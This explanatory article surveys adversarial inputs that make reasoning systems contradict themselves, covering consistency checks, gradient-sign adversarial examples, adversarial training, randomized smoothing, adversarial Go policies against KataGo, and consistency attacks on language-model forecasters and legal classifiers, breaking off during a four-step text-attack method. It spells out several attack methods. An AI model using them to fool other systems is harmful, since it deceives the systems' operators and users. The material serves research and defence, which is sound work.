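# Adversarial inputs that make reasoning systems contradict themselves

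## What does it mean for a system to contradict itself, and what does an adversary add?

An inference system is anything that turns observations into answers, probabilities or decisions. Examples include a spam filter, software that estimates the state of a power grid from its meters, a doctor who combines test results by Bayes' rule, and the language model behind a chatbot. Depending on the system, observations may be pixels, sensor readings, documents or a sentence that a user types. A local output is an answer that the system gives to one input, at one step or through one of its components.

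Other people often choose part of what a reasoning system observes, and some of them want it to go wrong. An input chosen for that purpose is an adversarial observation. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks on learned systems, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of them. Much of the field concerns single errors, such as a car's vision system classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Recognising that kind of error requires knowing what the sign really was, whereas a contradiction can be recognised without knowing the right answer. If a forecasting program gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, a person who knows nothing about the bill can tell that the program has made a mistake.

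### The consistency rule

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this observation a general form. They wanted to test systems on tasks where nobody can mark the answers, either because the system outplays every human examiner or because the truth lies in the future. Write f for the system, x₁, x₂, … for its inputs and y₁, y₂, … for the correct outputs, which exist but may be unknown. A consistency rule pairs a relation P among inputs with a relation Q among outputs, chosen so that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the correct outputs. The system is consistent with respect to that rule if, for all inputs,

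P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If someone finds inputs that satisfy P while the system's outputs break Q, at least one of those outputs is wrong, because the correct outputs satisfy Q. Fluri et al. describe a forecaster that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whether or not that figure is right, the forecaster must assign Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team cannot win the tournament without doing so. If it assigns a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

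One counterexample is enough to prove that a system violates a consistency rule. Proving that none exists is much harder, and for some rules, such as invariance to small adversarial changes, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

The simplest rules require invariance, which means that inputs with the same meaning should get the same output. A question about whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below half by 2035 should get one answer however it is worded. Rules of logic also require a claim and its negation to get opposite verdicts. A system that answered "yes" to everything would pass every paraphrase test but fail every negation test. *CAPE* (2025), a study of how language models fill in personality questionnaires, tested 38 pairs of statements that should get similar scores and 73 pairs that should get opposite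 ones, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models handled the similar pairs well but struggled with the opposed ones. The second result needs some caution, since a person could reasonably half-agree with both statements about trust.

The probabilities of an event and its complement must sum to one. Bayes' rule also requires that P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), because both sides are the probability that A and B happen together. A forecaster might give A a probability of 50%, B 40%, A given B 50%, and B given A 80%. Each figure looks plausible on its own, but the left side is 0.20 and the right side is 0.40, so the forecaster has given two different probabilities for the same joint event.

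Other rules link outputs across time or across components. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record time must not rise from one year to the next. An assistant that gets the same question at the start and end of a conversation, with nothing relevant in between, should give the same answer both times. Two sensors on a car that measure the distance to the same obstacle should agree within their margins of error.

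A rule proves an error only if P really implies Q, which is a matter of judgement in natural language. Fluri and his co-authors checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that some might still describe slightly different events. Contradictions can also arise by chance, because many language models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency in Language Models* that testers who increase this randomness can inflate the inconsistency they measure, because the model is made to use words it would normally avoid. To show that an attacker caused a contradiction, testers first need to know how often the system contradicts itself without an attack.

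Novikova and her co-authors surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of "consistency". Some studies define the term in ways that conflict with one another, and others leave it undefined. Consistency is often confused with agreement between a system's statements and a reference text. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), another survey, uses "factual consistency" for agreement with single facts in a knowledge base and "logical consistency" for a wider property that includes not contradicting oneself. The rule with P and Q concerns the system's own outputs, taken together.

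### Outputs that agree in pairs and fail together

In all the examples so far, a few outputs visibly contradict each other when compared. Comparing outputs two at a time doesn't reveal a less visible kind of contradiction.

Let A, B and C each be either 0 or 1, and suppose three judges each look at two of them. The first reports that A and B differ, the second that B and C differ, and the third that A and C differ. Any two of these reports can be true together. The first and second are true if A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, the first and third if A = 1 and B = C = 0, and the second and third if A = B = 0 and C = 1. But all three cannot be true, because there are only two possible values, so if A and C both differ from B, they must be equal. Of the eight possible settings, no report is true in the two where A, B and C are all equal, and exactly two are true in each of the other six.

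Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010), in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*, trace the example to a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer who does not want his daughter to marry shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks which of them hold a gem. With three boxes, the suitor must mark at least two alike, both full or both empty, and the seer has him open two such boxes. One always turns out full and the other empty. With ordinary boxes, a suitor guessing at random would be right one time in four. Liang and his co-authors point out that the seer could produce this effect with a mechanism under the table that lets him move gems in and out of the closed boxes. Someone who knows which boxes will be compared, and can move the gems to suit, never has to commit to a single arrangement.

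The pattern extends to larger sets. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies programs that assemble claims from many documents. It proves that for any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N−1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is not. The construction takes N items and N−1 labels and claims, for each pair of items, that their labels differ. Four items and three labels give six such claims. Two items must share a label, so at least one claim must be false, but dropping any one of the six makes the rest satisfiable. Checking the claims three or even five at a time would find nothing wrong. The paper calls a set like this, which is inconsistent only as a whole, a minimal unsatisfiable subset. It also describes a chain of claims, each saying that one two-valued quantity is "the same" as the next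 or "different" from it, with a last claim that joins the end of the chain to its start. The chain is consistent only if the number of "different" links is even, so changing any single link switches the whole set between consistent and inconsistent. An inspector looking only at that link would see an unremarkable claim.

These sets lack a global assignment, meaning one choice of values for all the quantities that fits every local output. Abramsky (2020), in *Contextuality*, defines this exactly. Each context c, a set of features that can be observed together, yields a description D_c of those features. The descriptions are locally consistent if any two of them agree on the features they share. They are globally consistent if there is one description of all the features that reduces to each D_c when the features outside c are left out. Abramsky illustrates local consistency without global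 consistency with the Penrose tribar, a drawing of a triangle that nobody could build, although each corner looks like a possible solid joint. *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox* (2015) finds the same structure in databases whose tables do not derive from any single master table, and in circles of sentences that refer to one another, as in the liar paradox.

Abramsky's treatment also covers judges who are confident but not certain. Suppose the three judges give probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ to their reports of a difference. Whenever the third report is true, at least one of the others is false, so p₃ is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), which means that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 2. Three equally confident judges can therefore each be at most two-thirds sure. If each is 90% sure, the sum is 2.7, and no distribution over A, B and C gives those probabilities, although any two of them are compatible.

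In quantum physics, Abramsky's subject, measured statistics violate inequalities of this type even when nobody has made a mistake. He concludes that the measured quantities have no values independent of the context of measurement. This explanation doesn't apply to a system that reports on bank balances or traffic, because the things it describes have definite states. If no global assignment fits the system's outputs, at least one output is false.

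Ordinary algorithms can contradict themselves without an adversary. In belief propagation, a standard method for large probabilistic models, each part of the model exchanges messages with its neighbours until the beliefs settle. *Categorical Belief Propagation* (ter Horst, Mahadevan and Zambrano, 2026) describes how this can fail when the connections form loops, even if every update follows the local rule correctly. The messages may never settle, or they may settle on beliefs that depend on the starting point or conflict with what the model as a whole implies.

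### Error and warranted revision

A system that breaks a sound consistency rule has made an error, but a system can also be consistently wrong, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. Fluri et al. therefore warn against trusting a model merely because it passes their checks, and He et al. write that "consistency should not be equated with truth".

The distinction matters in practice when a system repairs its own contradictions. He and his co-authors designed a method to keep the largest consistent subset of the claims it receives. If an adversary plants three false claims that agree with one another and each contradict one true claim, the largest consistent subset excludes the true claim. The method cannot detect this because it checks only whether claims are compatible. They acknowledge a milder version of this problem. Conflicts may reflect honest disagreement between sources or different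 levels of detail, and automatic deletion may then suppress valid minority evidence.

A system also doesn't contradict itself if it changes its answer when the evidence has changed. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance in the morning and 80% once clouds have gathered has answered two different questions, because each forecast is conditional on the evidence at the time. P in the rule must therefore require that the two inputs carry the same relevant information; otherwise Q does not follow. Borderline cases occur even in chess. Fluri and his co-authors compared chess programs' evaluations before and after the program's own recommended move, which should leave the expected result unchanged. They expected small differences, on the order of one divided by the number of half-moves left, because uncertainty shrinks as a game goes on, and they did not count these as failures.

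In conversation, it is harder to distinguish a contradiction from a justified change of answer. A user's remark may be a fact, an argument, or just an expression of displeasure, and whether the system should have changed its answer depends on how much evidence the remark contained. Predictions that influence what they predict are also difficult to judge. If people act on a warning and avert the danger, a lower forecast afterwards may be correct. Fluri and his co-authors concede that their current framework does not handle such cases.

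### What the adversary can do, and why it would bother

An adversary can deliberately search for inputs that make a system contradict itself. On ordinary inputs, a good system may do so rarely and where it hardly matters, but in tests on chess programs, a directed search found more of the severe contradictions than random sampling did. Often the adversary has to change only one of the system's answers, because the changed answer then contradicts another that the system gives normally.

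How dangerous this is depends on the threat model, which states what the adversary can change, know and query, and under what limits. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving systems that take written input and explain their reasoning in words, gives an unusually complete threat model. Its attacker has black-box access, meaning it can submit inputs and read the resulting explanations and planned paths, but can't see the model's internals or confidence scores. It may change capital letters, scramble words or add noise to characters in the text, but may not insert new instructions or alter the camera input. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), by contrast, the adversary only publishes material on the web, as anybody can, and hopes that future models will learn from it.

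An adversary's position matters as well as its knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between outsiders who can only place content where a system will read it, users with legitimate but limited access, and suppliers who can tamper with the model or its tools. A person who writes a web page controls one document among many, while a user controls the question. Someone who can interfere with a sensor controls a reading for which the system may have no second source.

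An attacker's chance of success grows with the number of queries. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. To get a contradiction, an attacker also needs at least two outputs, perhaps from separate sessions so that the system cannot read its earlier answer and repeat it.

Finally, adversaries differ in whether they have to tell the truth. NIST lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems, which cover control over data, labels, code and the model, and access to queries, but none concerns truthfulness. A company that faces penalties for false statements, for example, may still be free to choose which true ones to publish. Fact-checking will not stop an attack that works under that limit.

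Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers had a common standard. The attacker could change each image by no more than a small fixed distance, and researchers measured the damage by the classifier's accuracy. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models has stalled, notes that no such standard exists for text. Researchers do not agree on which prompts count as valid attacks, and success is often a matter of opinion when the output is free prose. Success rates from two studies with different threat models are therefore hard to compare. Deliberate attacks on consistency have also had little study, and Novikova and her co-authors listed them among the underexplored topics of 2025.

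"Strategic inconsistency" describes a contradiction that somebody causes for their own benefit. It is not an established technical term, and it covers three rather different aims.

The plainest thing an adversary can gain from a contradiction is profit. Suppose a system buys bets at prices set by its own probabilities and gives 60% both to an event and to its complement. A trader can sell it two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the event happens and the other paying a dollar if it does not. The trader takes in $1.20, pays out a dollar whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents. This is arbitrage. The trader needs no opinion about the event, but the system must act on both of its answers.

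Another adversary may want the contradiction to be noticed, either to discredit the system or to stop it from working. NIST calls the second an availability breakdown, an attack that keeps others from timely and reliable use of a service. A contradiction can cause one if operators lose confidence in the system or if the system halts whenever its components disagree, so a safety rule that requires halting makes the attack easier.

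Perhaps more often, the adversary wants a particular answer in one context. A spammer, for example, needs a message to get through the filter. If the filter would have blocked the same message in other words, it contradicts itself in the full sense of the rule, but the spammer gains nothing from the contradiction and would prefer that nobody compare the two results.

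## How can a tiny change to an input reverse the output?

An adversarial example breaks the invariance rule, under which inputs with the same meaning should get the same output. An attacker takes an input that the system classifies correctly and alters it, usually too slightly for a person to notice, until the system misclassifies it. Because the original output was correct, the new one must be the error.

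### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Training a neural network adjusts its weights until its outputs fit the images. Szegedy and his colleagues instead kept a trained network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network classify x + r as l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for l, which falls as the network's output gets closer to l.

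The search succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although the average distortion was only about 0.0065. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size.

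The attack also carried over between networks. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while random noise of nearly twice the size never did. Across all pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2% to 87%, and some examples fooled networks trained on entirely different images. An attacker who can't see inside a system can therefore build adversarial examples on their own model and submit them to the target.

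### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained that many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total. If an attacker can change each of n values by at most ε, they do the most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. This changes the total by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

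In a classifier that adds up 1,000 weighted input values, with weights of size 0.1, changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 so that all the effects go against the correct class moves the score by 1.0. If the classifier favoured that class by 0.8, the score is now −0.2 and the answer flips. When the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The adversarial shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with its square root, so testing a system with random noise gives little idea of its worst case.

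A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors supposed that near any given input it comes close enough for the same method to work. Their gradient-sign method starts from an image x, its correct label y and a cost J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on that image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope of the cost with respect to each pixel. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope, which is +1 where brightening the pixel would raise the cost and −1 where darkening it would. Multiplying the signs by ε and adding them to the image gives the adversarial example:

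x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The method takes only one gradient calculation, but the attacker needs white-box access to the network or to a substitute whose adversarial examples also fool that network. No other change within the same limit does more damage to a linear classifier. For a deep network, the method only approximates the most damaging change, though often well. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a simple classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. On a colour photograph, a change the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record altered the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

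### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to add adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. In its general form, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and Δ is the set of permitted changes. The inner step finds the most damaging change to each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to limit the damage. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary images and gradient-sign examples, and the network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped. Two versions of it left error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel. The adversarially trained network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes.

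The 17.9% figure also describes resistance to the attack the network trained on. A network can learn to resist one large step and still fail against several small ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes projected gradient descent, introduced by Madry and colleagues, as the standard attack for both training and testing. This attack recalculates the gradient many times and, after each step, moves the input back inside the permitted range.

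Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so testers run a collection of strong attacks and count the images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower that limit.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

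Randomised smoothing is a defence with a proof that limits how much a small change to an input can affect the output. The system makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value, classifies the noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If an attacker moves the input a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can't change much.

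*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns this into an exact bound. Let p_A be a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and p_B an upper limit on the share for any rival. The answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the winning answer gets 90% of the votes. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that one can safely set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives all the other votes to a single rival. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

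With the same noise, the score of the linear classifier with 1,000 inputs varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 1.58, so the correct class gets 69% of the votes and R is about 0.25. The attack that moved each input by 0.01 has a length of 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32, which is outside the certified distance. The attack still succeeds because smoothing does not move a linear classifier's decision boundary and only measures how far away it is.

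High dimensions make the certificate weaker than it looks. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, a common limit in robustness tests, produces a change of length 1.74. A radius of 0.64 doesn't cover that, although the altered image may look the same to a person. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that, without further assumptions about the underlying classifier, Gaussian noise can certify only this ball of equal radius in every direction. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes some later methods that certify other shapes. The vote shares are estimated by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a smoothed classifier that mistakes a bus for an ostrich can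 still have a large certified radius.

### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Szegedy and his co-authors thought adversarial examples were rare pockets that random sampling would almost never hit. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes how later researchers challenged this view by showing that the examples fill dense regions. The linear account also relies on a doubtful assumption, that an image and its altered copy lie within one region where the network behaves as a single linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's function bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. Many small changes to an input can still add up to a large change in a linear classifier's output, but local linearity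 can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) looks for the cause in the data. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, adjusted to average zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps to predict the label on ordinary images, but an adversary can change the images so that it points to the wrong label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

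To test this, Ilyas and his co-authors altered images until a standard network assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture that anyone would still call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new networks reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. This suggests that the alterations contained patterns that help classify ordinary images, because the new networks should have learned nothing useful from meaningless quirks of the first network.

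Some of the 63.3% accuracy may have come from visible features, because a picture altered towards "cat" can end up looking very slightly like a cat. To address this, the researchers ran a second version of the experiment in which they gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that anything visible in them pointed to the wrong answer on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks can learn the same fragile but predictive features. In a comparison of five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled pictures were also easier to fool with transferred examples.

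Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this can't explain every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are. It reasons that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

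More recent explanations concern how a network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference on ordinary images, but an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features at once so that their interference adds up on a target feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and a standard image classifier that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, so it doesn't replace the older explanations.

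The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon its fragile features, so it has fewer features to pack into the same space. On average, the abandoned features interfered more with other features than the kept ones did.

### Image models in 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain far less robust than human vision, despite more than a decade of work on defences. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

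Salvatore and his co-authors estimated how many independent directions there are in which all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence can vary. Real photographs of a class vary in about 20 directions, while the network's "cat" images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. The "cat" images therefore fill nearly the whole space, and almost any other picture is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust networks' classes had far more dimensions than real photographs do.

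The correlation fits the theory but doesn't show which factor causes the other, and it may partly result from how the researchers collected the images. They started each sample as random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, so the measured dimension partly reflects the vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

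Training on captions doesn't remove the problem. CLIP, a 2021 model that rates how well an image matches a text, scores real photographs at about 0.3 for a vague description. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise until it scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and the resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions. They got much the same result for a string of random letters. These results show how loosely CLIP ties images to words, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed on newer chatbots that accept pictures.

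Transfer also remains a practical concern. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested image models for use in voting and found none with a transfer rate of zero, though the rate for one pair of models was only 0.6%. The study counts every misclassified adversarial example as a transfer, so some of that 0.6% could be ordinary mistakes.

### Equivalent positions in Go

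A Go position can't be changed by an invisibly small amount, as an image can, because each stone is either on the board or not. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, therefore needed another definition of "the same input". They added one or two stones to a position where they could not affect the result, mostly inside territory that one player already controlled. They tested programs in the style of AlphaZero, which combine a search that looks ahead with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

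The researchers used a strong version of KataGo, the best open-source Go program, as the examiner. They counted two positions as equivalent if the same player was to move and the examiner's estimates of the win probability differed by no more than 0.1. An attack succeeded if the target handled the original position well but, on the altered board, either misjudged the win probability by at least 0.5 or chose a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least 0.5. Because the examiner might make the same mistakes as the target, the researchers made it consider the move that had been best on the original board.

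To attack KataGo, researchers altered positions from 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself by adding stones meant to be meaningless. KataGo simulated 50 continuations per move, which is enough for superhuman play. In 58% of the games, at least one altered position made it misjudge the winner, and in 68%, at least one made it choose a losing move. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try, so these percentages don't show how often KataGo would err in practice. Three amateur players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample. They recognised all the bad moves that networks chose without simulating continuations, but only 70% of those chosen with simulation.

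Lan and colleagues found that the programs relied too heavily on the most recent move. When the researchers averaged the network's suggestions over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the network alone fell from 84% to 58%. The two-stone attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the altered boards are unrealistic. KataGo also receives the recent moves as input, and the added stones imply that it has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could make it resign and would not need to alter the board. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary that could only play legal moves in a full game. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network during its own search.

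The first adversary that Wang and his co-authors trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, and won under scoring rules for computer Go that let dead stones count. Lan and his co-authors object that KataGo would have won under the usual human way of judging a finished game. That objection doesn't apply to the second adversary, which Wang and his co-authors trained after blocking the passing trick. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. This adversary won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing well.

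KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to the training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but after further training against the new version, the adversary won 92% of games. The second defence was nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn. The last attacker still won 90% of games, or 42% when the defender searched much longer. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause of the vulnerability.

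Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The shape of the stones inside it varied, but this had little effect on the correct play, and people found each version about equally easy to handle. The programs had learned to resist particular shapes without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist any fixed attack took little computation, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program. In their nine-round contest, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

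## How are contradictory answers found, and what are they worth?

To find contradictions, a searcher picks questions whose answers are linked by a consistency rule, asks the system each one separately and compares the answers. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, this search doesn't have to start from a correct answer. Fluri and colleagues used this method on chess programs, forecasters and models that judge legal cases.

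### Random and directed search in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, through 0, a draw, to 1, a certain win. The researchers tested whether its ratings follow four rules. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights should leave the rating unchanged, and so should exchanging White's and Black's set-ups. A forced move should not change the rating, because the player has no choice, and the move Leela recommends should change it very little.

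Leela usually passed these tests. On 200,000 random positions without pawns, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. When the players' set-ups were exchanged in 400,000 positions from a database of games, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. A few of the failures were severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

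Fluri and colleagues then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied the most promising positions and kept those where Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed most. They ran it three times against a version of Leela that searched 1,600 nodes per position.

| Difference in rating | Random positions | Genetic search (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
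| above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| above 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

The directed search found fewer small differences than random sampling, but four to ten times as many above 0.5. The random positions therefore look harder for Leela only if a tester counts every disagreement rather than focusing on blunders.

These positions would be of limited use to an opponent. The algorithm could place pieces anywhere, but a player would have to reach the position through legal moves in a real game. The Go adversary that got KataGo to build a ring of stones won through legal play, so its wins are better evidence of a weakness that an opponent could exploit.

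### Forecasts and legal verdicts

To test forecasting, the researchers put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to 1, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also had strong violations in 12.5% of the paraphrase tests and 16.0% of the tests on quantities that can only rise or only fall over time. On the Bayes' rule tests, its rate was 58.8%, only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo's 68.6%.

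The figure for Bayes' rule looks worse than the others partly because of how the researchers measured it. They took the square root of the difference between P(A | B) P(B) and P(B | A) P(A), so a difference of only 0.04 between the two products counted as a strong violation. The researchers also tested how much chance contributed by asking exactly the same question four times. Chance accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases.

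The legal tests show how much an attacker gains from seeing inside a model. A classifier read the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether the court would find a violation. Rewording one fact at random changed few verdicts, and only those where the classifier had been close to undecided. The researchers then used the classifier's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it relies on each part of the text, to find and reword the most important fact, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. This flipped 50% of the "no violation" verdicts but only 7% of the "violation" verdicts. An applicant who wanted a finding of violation would need only the favourable wording, just as a spammer needs only a message that gets past the filter.

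A second legal test concerned bail. For each of 1,560 real defendants, the researchers wrote ten altered versions of the criminal record, each clearly better or clearly worse than the original. In 78 cases, or 5%, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the real record but did not refuse it on a worse one.

These models are all several generations old, but later systems still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecaster that searches the news and then answers with GPT-5.1. Its probabilities for an event and its complement should sum to 1, but the squared error in that sum averaged 0.047, a typical miss of about 0.22. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, the average was 0.224, a typical miss of about 0.47. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, and the questions differ from those in the GPT-4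 study, so comparing the two studies' figures can't show which model is more consistent.

The size of a contradiction also depends on how researchers get a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. When the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to its first word, the sum was off by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote its probability as a number, the sum was off by 0.122 on average. The first method's sums were too low on average, and the second's were slightly too high.

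### Searching for contradictions in text

An attacker who alters a chess position can use the rules of chess to determine which positions are equivalent. Sentences have no such rules, and a small edit can change the correct answer as well as the system's answer. Three groups of researchers found different ways around this problem.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, avoided the need for a right answer. They attacked a model that reads a premise and a hypothesis, decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and explains its decision in a sentence. The attack has four steps:

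1. Train a second network to run the explainer backwards, so that it takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis that might have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation that the model has given and write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by recasting the sentence. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement to the second network, with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
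4. Submit the new hypothesis to the model and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

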